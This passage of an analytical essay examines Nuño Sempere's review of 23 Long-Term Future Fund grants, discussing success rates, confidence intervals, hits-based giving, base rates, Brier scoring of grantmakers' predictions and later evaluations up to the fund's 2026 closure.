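| Top two categories | 28 grants, including the five set aside | 11 (39%) | 33% |
| Top category only | 17 grants with a known result | 6 (35%) | 35% |
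| Top category only | 23 scored grants | 6 (26%) | 22% |

The success rate among the 17 known grants is about the same whether measured by number of grants or by dollars, because the successes averaged about $30,000 and the failures about $32,000.

### Where "30 to 40%" may come from

Sempere did not explain how he arrived at his "30 to 40% success rate". Two of the reconstructed calculations in the table fit it. If he divided the 11 successes by all 28 grants, he would get 39% by number and 33% by money, which closely matches his range. That would be an odd method, though, because the five grants he declined to judge would count as failures.

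He may instead have ignored the unknowns and counted only the top category as successes, which gives 35% either way. A grant that went "as successful as expected" would then not count as a success. That is a strict standard, though a hits-based funder might find it useful.

The figure may instead be a rough impression. Sempere gave it in a list of loose observations, which he introduced by saying he had no grand conclusions. He judged only six of the 23 grants to have fallen short, though readers could easily take the figure to mean that most of them failed.

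### The six unknown grants

Counting the six unknown grants as failures is too pessimistic, since Sempere followed up on some quiet grantees and found that they had done work. Assuming that the six did as well as the other 17 is probably too optimistic, because failures tend to leave less evidence online than successes do. The success rate for all 23 grants would be 57% if two of the six succeeded and 61% if three did, and a rate around there seems a reasonable guess.

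The unknown grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest, probably because they include CFAR's $150,000 grant. That grant is larger than the total for any of the three middle categories. It can't be in the top category either, because Robert Miles's $39,000 grant leaves only $139,500 for the other five grants there. So if Sempere used the announced amounts, CFAR's grant was either among the six unknowns or among the five grants he set aside. It is unlikely to have been set aside, because that would leave $45,000 for the other four grants in that group, only slightly more than the $42,400 total of the four smallest awards in the two rounds. Without CFAR, the unknown grants average about $28,000, much like the others.

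Larger grants were therefore not generally harder to assess, but Sempere reached no verdict on the largest grant of the two rounds, which made up 15% of all the money.

### What 17 grants can establish

Even if every score is right, 17 grants is a small sample, so an estimate of how often grants of this kind succeed has to allow for luck. The Wilson interval is a common way to do this. Suppose each of n grants has the same chance p of succeeding. The number of successes then varies around np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed number of successes is within 1.96 standard deviations of np.

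For 11 successes out of 17, the interval runs from about 41% to 83%. If the true chance of success were 41%, one would expect seven successes with a standard deviation of about two, so 11 would be near the top of the plausible range. If it were 83%, one would expect 14, and 11 would be near the bottom. Counting the unknowns as failures gives 11 out of 23, with an interval of 29% to 67%.

The true uncertainty is likely to be larger than these intervals suggest, because they treat the grants as independent draws from a single pool. The same few managers chose all the grants, most of them in one round, so a shared misjudgement could have led to several bad grants. The first interval also doesn't account for any difference between the 17 known grants and the six unknown ones.

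Some of the scores were also wrong. Later that June, Sempere published *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), in which he warned readers about mistakes in his earlier reviews. He estimated that his LTFF review had contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones "out of 24 grants", although the review covered 28 grants and scored 23. His review of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors about at least three of them. He did not say which grants he had got wrong, or whether the published table already included the corrections. Few people had seen the individual scores, so few could have pointed out further mistakes.

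Two wrong scores could change the success rate considerably in a sample this small. If Sempere had mistaken two failures for successes, the corrected rate among the 17 known grants would be 9 of 17, or 53% (Wilson interval 31% to 74%). If he had mistaken two successes for failures, it would be 13 of 17, or 76% (53% to 90%). The rate would stay at 65% if he had made one mistake in each direction, or if he had only confused "more successful than expected" with "as successful as expected".

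### Too many failures, or too few?

Sempere found the success rate "intuitively disappointing", but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for a hits-based giver. One commenter, by contrast, thought the results looked so good that the fund was perhaps not taking enough risk.

The second view has some support. If all 17 known grants had each had less than a 10% chance of success, like the long shots Open Philanthropy was willing to back, one would expect about two successes at most, and 11 would be practically impossible.

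Sempere replied that failures are good news only if the available projects resemble a bag of golden tickets, sure things and duds. Suppose that a sure thing is worth 1, and that one in 20 of the other items is a golden ticket worth 100 while the rest are worthless. The other items are then worth 5 each on average, so a buyer who never gets a dud is choosing badly. But Sempere doubted that real projects are so all-or-nothing. For example, he expected the value of work by GovAI, an AI governance organisation, to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases can account for most of the total. Repeated failures would not make him more excited about GovAI.

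But a success would raise his estimates of how good such an organisation was on average and how much its results varied. He compared this to hearing that somebody had beaten the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The winner might be another of the world's best players, or an erratic player having an extremely good day.

To test these readings, suppose a fund makes ten grants of equal size. Three achieve nothing, six do what they promised and are worth one unit each, and the tenth does what it promised and is worth 100 units. The success rate is 70%, and the tenth grant accounts for 94% of the total value of 106 units.

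If the six ordinary successes had failed as well, the success rate would fall to 10%, but the fund would still have 100 of its 106 units. If instead the six had succeeded and the tenth grant had failed, the rate would be 60%, but the fund would have just six units. A very good portfolio may have a low success rate, as Sempere suggested, but so may a worthless one, so a low rate is not evidence that the fund took the right amount of risk.

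The commenter's inference has the same problem, since the original portfolio has both a high success rate and an enormous hit. The commenter's underlying worry, that a fund might favour projects that look typical or safe and so systematically miss the outliers, is more serious. In the invented portfolio, such a fund would turn down the tenth applicant as too strange and fund another ordinary success instead. It would lose 99 units, but nobody would notice because the success rate would still be 70%.

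A fund that carefully avoided outliers could do worse than a lottery. If one application in 50 were worth 100 units, random grants would average at least two units each, while a fund that always avoided the outliers would average at most one. The commenter thought it implausible that the LTFF was doing worse than a lottery.

A fund may be missing outliers if its best grants produce a smaller share of the total value than expected. The commenter described a funder who expects the best 20% of grants to produce 80% of the value but later finds that they produced only 50%. Outcomes may be less heavy-tailed than the funder thought, the selection process may be missing the best projects, or the funder may have been unlucky. Bad luck is hard to rule out in a small sample. If one grant in 50 is an outlier, a fund that makes 23 grants has a 63% chance of getting none. Sempere's table doesn't allow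 this comparison between expected and actual value, because it contains no estimate of how much value the best grants produced. The commenter later concluded that the first reaction had probably "misfired", since the share of grants that beat or missed expectations doesn't straightforwardly show how much risk a fund takes.

A grantee may fail to deliver, or may deliver something that turns out not to matter. A conference, for example, is very likely to take place but may have only a small chance of changing anything. Sempere mostly judged whether grantees had done what the money was for, so the 65% success rate is closer to the share of grants that delivered than to the share that mattered. A fund could do well on delivery while taking very large risks on impact, and it would have good reason to want both.

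Commenters on *Review of past grants* later argued over the same distinction. The manager who had been the main evaluator of the unfinished video game said that almost any early-stage entrepreneurial project of this kind ends with little to show for it. Another commenter accepted this for research and career changes, but not for digital content. This commenter argued that nobody can predict whether a video will become popular, but that whether it gets made at all "shouldn't be a big roll of the dice". A third complained that hits-based giving had made it impossible to call anything a mistake, because everybody expected most projects to fail.

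That last complaint is fair. A funder can excuse any single failure by pointing to its successes only if it has had some.

### Were the fund's expectations about right?

Another reader of Sempere's review thought he had framed the results wrongly. Leaving out the unknowns, six grants did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. The reader took this near-even split as a sign of good calibration, meaning the fund had judged fairly accurately how successful its grants were likely to be.

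Using the scores to judge the managers' calibration is better than using them to call the success rate disappointing, because Sempere's categories compare results with expectations. But an even split is weak evidence of calibration. Managers who had badly overrated six grants and badly underrated six others would produce the same count. The even split also leaves out the six unknowns. If four of them fell short and the other two went as expected, the split would be six better, seven as expected and ten worse.

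Heavy-tailed outcomes create another problem. Suppose the ten grants in the invented portfolio had looked equally promising beforehand, and the managers had correctly predicted a total value of 106. They would have expected 10.6 units from each grant, so nine grants would have fallen short and one would have done far better, even though the forecast for the portfolio was exactly right. Good forecasters should see about as many grants above expectations as below only if "expected" refers to a typical result. If it refers to the average value, most grants should fall short. Sempere asked whether each grant had achieved its purpose, which is closer to the typical result, so the reader may well be right about the managers' sense of what grantees could deliver. But this wouldn't show whether the managers could also tell which projects might be worth a hundred times as much as the others. A proper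 test of either skill needs forecasts that the managers wrote down in advance.

### Looking for the hits

In its later rewrite of Karnofsky's essay, Coefficient Giving expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as expected, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. Sempere's results look compatible with the first two expectations. He could not check the third because his categories don't reflect total value, a weakness he acknowledged.

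A commenter who wanted a category for extreme successes thought that Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, might belong in it. Roam was not in Sempere's sample because its $20,000 grant, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 announcement, came after the rounds he reviewed. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former manager names seven public grantees who stand out among the fund's "great" grants. Only one of them, Robert Miles, appears in the two rounds that Sempere covered.

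Miles's $39,000 was less than 5% of the money Sempere scored. The comments on *Review of past grants* contain a little evidence of what Miles's videos achieved. One commenter knew of people who traced their decisions to work on AI safety to the videos, but of nobody who had made such a decision because of a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips, even though the game had attracted over 450,000 players in its first 11 days. The manager who had evaluated the video game grant replied that several people had told him they found safety ideas through the paperclip game, and guessed that it would have been worth more than $100,000.

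## Using past results to judge new grants

A fund manager can start from the results of earlier grants when estimating how likely a new project is to succeed. The manager picks a reference class, a group of past grants similar to the new one, and calculates the share that succeeded, called the base rate. The manager then raises or lowers the base rate to fit the applicant, and weights the resulting probability by how much good a success would do. Sempere thought that the results of similar grants might predict new results fairly well.

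### From a base rate to a decision

The simplest estimate for the next grant is the raw success rate, but this can be silly in a small sample. A fund whose only grant succeeded should not conclude that all its grants will. A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely until some results come in. After s successes and f failures, the estimated chance that the next grant succeeds is then

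(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. For the fund with a single success, the estimated chance that its next grant succeeds is 2/3. In Sempere's review, the 17 grants with known results include 11 successes and 6 failures, which gives 12/19, or 63%. Counting the six unknown grants as failures gives 12/25, or 48%. The prior barely changes the estimates, since the raw rates are 65% and 48%, but counting the unknown grants as failures lowers the estimate by 15 percentage points.

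To adjust the odds for a particular applicant, the manager needs to know how successful grantees differed from unsuccessful ones. If, for example, 80% of the successful grantees and 40% of the unsuccessful ones had done similar work before (Sempere gave no such figures), experience would double an applicant's odds of success from 12:7 to 24:7, a 77% chance. Inexperience would be a third as common among the successful grantees (20% against 60%), so it would cut the odds to 4:7, a 36% chance.

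Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the LTFF, gave a rough example of the last step, weighing by value, in a reply to Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023). He guessed that a campaign for a law on AI training had a 4% chance of success, and that the law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The campaign's expected benefit was therefore a cut of 400 in a million, or 400 "microdooms". He put a year's research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, at about 1.6 microdooms. Larsen called both estimates terrible, and noted that a badly made law could do harm. But he thought the estimates were better than nothing, and that ten hours' work on each would improve them a lot.

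By Larsen's numbers, the campaign will almost certainly fail but is still worth 250 times as much as the research. By comparison, using a success rate of 63% instead of 48% raises a grant's expected value by about a third. A manager may gain more from a better estimate of what success is worth than from a more precise base rate. Sempere's rate mostly reflects whether grantees delivered the work, so anyone using it also has to estimate how likely that work is to matter.

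The 63% rate also comes only from 23 grantees the managers had already chosen to fund. It might apply to a project that the same managers are about to approve, but it would probably be too high for an application they have not yet evaluated.

Neither figure applies directly to a later version of the fund, either. Commenters pointed out in 2021 that the LTFF had already changed a good deal since 2018, and it kept changing. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, describes high turnover among managers and a switch from three rounds a year to applications at any time. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and funded 34, or 16%. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, or 30%. The managers may have lowered their standards or the applicants may have improved, so the old success rate could be too high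 or too low for the later grants.

### What the successful grantees had in common

Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This suggested to him that people often work on something for free, show that they can do it and later get paid for it. Gooen, who had read all the evaluations, had a similar impression that people and groups who had already produced something valuable went on to produce more, while the others did less well. By this he meant actual results rather than apparent prestige.

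Sempere said this model had trade-offs but did not list them. An obvious one is that many people can't afford to work unpaid until they have something to show. Managers may also find it easier to recognise the past work of people they know. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, commented on Bergal's post that the fund's busy managers relied heavily on their personal networks. Known applicants were much more likely to get money, and the fund was less likely to find promising people from outside the movement.

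Most individuals with a research direction also did well in ways Sempere could see. Those who didn't seemed to have less well-defined plans, though some people with vaguer plans did well too. Sempere warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. To check this, someone who didn't know the results could rate how definite each plan was from the original write-ups, then compare the ratings with the outcomes.

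Grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what was planned, and Sempere guessed this was because their plans were more concrete. Workshops are also easier to verify than research. Individuals did better than organisations, but the sample contained few organisations. It also contained only one upskilling grant, which pays someone to learn new skills, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those grants work.

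Sempere did not publish counts for any of these groups, so readers cannot calculate their base rates. The groups would be very small anyway. If five grants of one type had produced four successes and a failure, the formula would give the next one a 71% chance of success, and one more failure would lower that to 63%. If a manager narrows the reference class to grants more like the new applicant's, the estimate is based on fewer grants.

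### Scoring the managers' predictions

Managers can check their own judgement only if they write down probabilities before making grants and define the outcomes clearly enough that two people would agree on whether they happened. For the Metaculus grant, a 70% chance that Metaculus would employ someone full time within a year would have been a suitable prediction, because managers could have checked it, unlike Habryka's "pretty confident".

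The Brier score is a common way to grade such predictions. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the predictions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, a manager might give one grantee an 80% chance of holding a workshop and another a 30% chance of publishing a paper. If the workshop takes place and the paper never appears, the score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.065. If the opposite happens, it is (0.8² + 0.7²)/2, or 0.565. A manager who said 50% for both would score 0.25 whatever happened.

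Open Philanthropy has done this on a large scale. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how its staff could add predictions to the internal write-up recommending a grant. Each prediction had a probability and a date, and staff later marked it true or false. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Others predicted that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, or that a trusted expert would think highly of the work.

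By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 382 as true and 361 as false. The predictions were fairly well calibrated overall, except that events staff had thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, but bad luck is not a very likely explanation, since a forecaster who was right 90% of the time would get three or more out of eight wrong only about 4% of the time.

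Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Prieto attributed this to low "resolution", the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. When about half the events happen, resolution can range from 0 to 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's was 0.037. A forecaster who gives every grant a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder choose between them. Prieto noted that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and was unsure whether better ones would be worth the time.

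The study has weaknesses that any fund copying it would face. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and might have settled ambiguous cases generously. Staff had not scored another 487 predictions that were due, often because they were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. A reader also suggested that an investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound confident.

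GiveWell, a charity evaluator known mainly for its work on global health, later did something similar. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 predictions from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Staff slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought were likely and slightly underestimated the chances of those they thought were unlikely. GiveWell had also made predictions about its own future analyses and then not done the analyses in time. Its staff and grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

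Predictions like these would have suited the LTFF, which made many small grants and so could have built a large sample quickly. According to a comment on Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, the fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At three predictions per grant, it could have collected about 750 in a year, roughly as many as Open Philanthropy had scored in total. Writing them might have taken only a few minutes per grant, but scoring them would have taken more time than such a small team could easily spare.

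### Later evaluations

Gooen said that Sempere's review was "meant to be built on". Sempere soon tried evaluating whole organisations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He set out the questions one would have to answer to quantify each organisation's impact, but did not produce numbers that would let him rank them. One was ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. A model ALLFED cited gave about 95% confidence that extra money for its work did more good than extra money for AI safety. With his own inputs, Sempere got roughly 50%. He looked at what the organisations had produced, but largely judged whether their plans made sense. For example, he could read one think tank's testimony to Congress, but could not tell whether it had affected policy.

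The 2021 review had no common scale for comparing a small success with a huge one, but a later project did. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative values of nine large grants, for example that one was worth three times as much as another. Sempere briefed the participants on the grants and later thought this might have biased their answers. The experiment collected informed opinions and did not independently measure outcomes. Sempere thought the method could be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but for important decisions he recommended explicitly modelling how each grant was supposed to have an effect.

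In her 2023 reflections, Bergal also named grants she considered "great", but she did not say how many grants had failed. She was mainly concerned with how the fund operated, including its slow replies to applicants. She had stopped requiring detailed public reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and 11% of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants with no public record. Bergal thought it was worth giving up some contribution to shared knowledge to make more good grants.

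Giving What We Can, which advises donors, judged the fund's decision process in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It concluded that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. It recommended the LTFF and allocated it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks, but said the LTFF needed to record its reasoning better and reply to applicants faster.

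This recommendation is weaker evidence than it may sound. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed that year, including planning and correspondence, and recommended the LTFF partly because it knew of no clearly better option. It acknowledged conflicts of interest and a lack of expertise in the area, and said it had limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up for evaluation. A sound process is a reason to expect good grants, but Giving What We Can did not check how many of the LTFF's past grants had succeeded.

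In *Review of past grants*, published in June 2024, Nicolae did look for outcomes. Besides the missing video game, Nicolae reported finding many grants to digital creators, career changers and independent researchers with little or nothing to show for the money. Nicolae did not list these grants or say how many had gone well, so the review gives no success rate. One commenter asked for an analysis of a fair sample, and someone at the fund offered to compare Nicolae's cases with the fund's internal progress reports.

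According to the replies to Nicolae, grantees by then sent progress reports every six months, which managers used when the same people applied again. The fund had sometimes paid grants in stages but had not done so for the game. A member of the fund's staff said that for a similar grant they would now try to tie payments to definite results, although agreeing on these could easily double the time needed to assess an application. They were wary of reclaiming money over poor progress unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand.

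Someone at the fund agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluations. The head of EA Funds had earlier suggested paying for independent reviews, but the fund had commissioned some work on this and was unhappy with the results. One commenter proposed spending 2% of the LTFF's grant money on an outside evaluator. At $1 million in grants a year, that would provide $60,000 for a review of three years' grants. Another suggested an automatic form that would show grantees their original application and ask how well they had met its aims, with random checks to encourage honest answers.

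Sempere's review doesn't seem to be widely remembered. A commenter who had studied EA Funds in 2022 said EA Funds had never published assessments of its past grants, and was almost certain nobody had done a retrospective analysis since. When another reader linked to Sempere's post, the commenter was surprised it existed, but thought a review of about two dozen grants didn't change their overall conclusion.

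### Why outcome reviews stayed rare

In the 2023 discussion where Larsen gave his estimates, Gooen offered several reasons why nobody regularly evaluated longtermist projects. He said a few large funders supplied most of the money and showed little interest in paying for evaluation. People with the right skills usually preferred to make grants or work in the field directly. Many people in the field were also friends, which made candid criticism harder. Sempere largely agreed, and thought it had been a mistake not to invest more in such evaluation seven years earlier.

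Another participant argued that longtermist work had no concrete feedback, so any evaluation would depend on the evaluator's view of the world. Jeff Kaufman, who worked on detecting pandemics early, thought this was overstated. His team could test, for example, how well it recognised known pathogens in genetic data. The other participant replied that evaluators would still have to guess how likely improvements in detection were to catch a catastrophic pandemic, and how much catching it early would help.

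Kaufman's answer justifies checking whether grantees deliver, which is most of what Sempere did. The objection is stronger against claims about how much a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

### The fund's closure and its successor

The LTFF's managers decided to close it in August 2026. By then, EA Funds counted more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Sempere had scored 23 of them, less than 3%. No systematic public review of the rest seems to have appeared.

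EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund at the same time, with a new team and a narrower focus on AI. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the new team did not take over the old name because the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The LTFF's success rates are therefore a poor guide to the new fund's grants, though they may still be better than no starting point for similar small, early-stage projects.

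The new fund also intends to practise hits-based giving. It plans to start publishing quarterly reports with some assessment of impact before the end of 2026, and has asked donors to judge it by those reports. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its evaluation of the LTFF cannot be relied on for the new fund. It plans a fresh evaluation in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.
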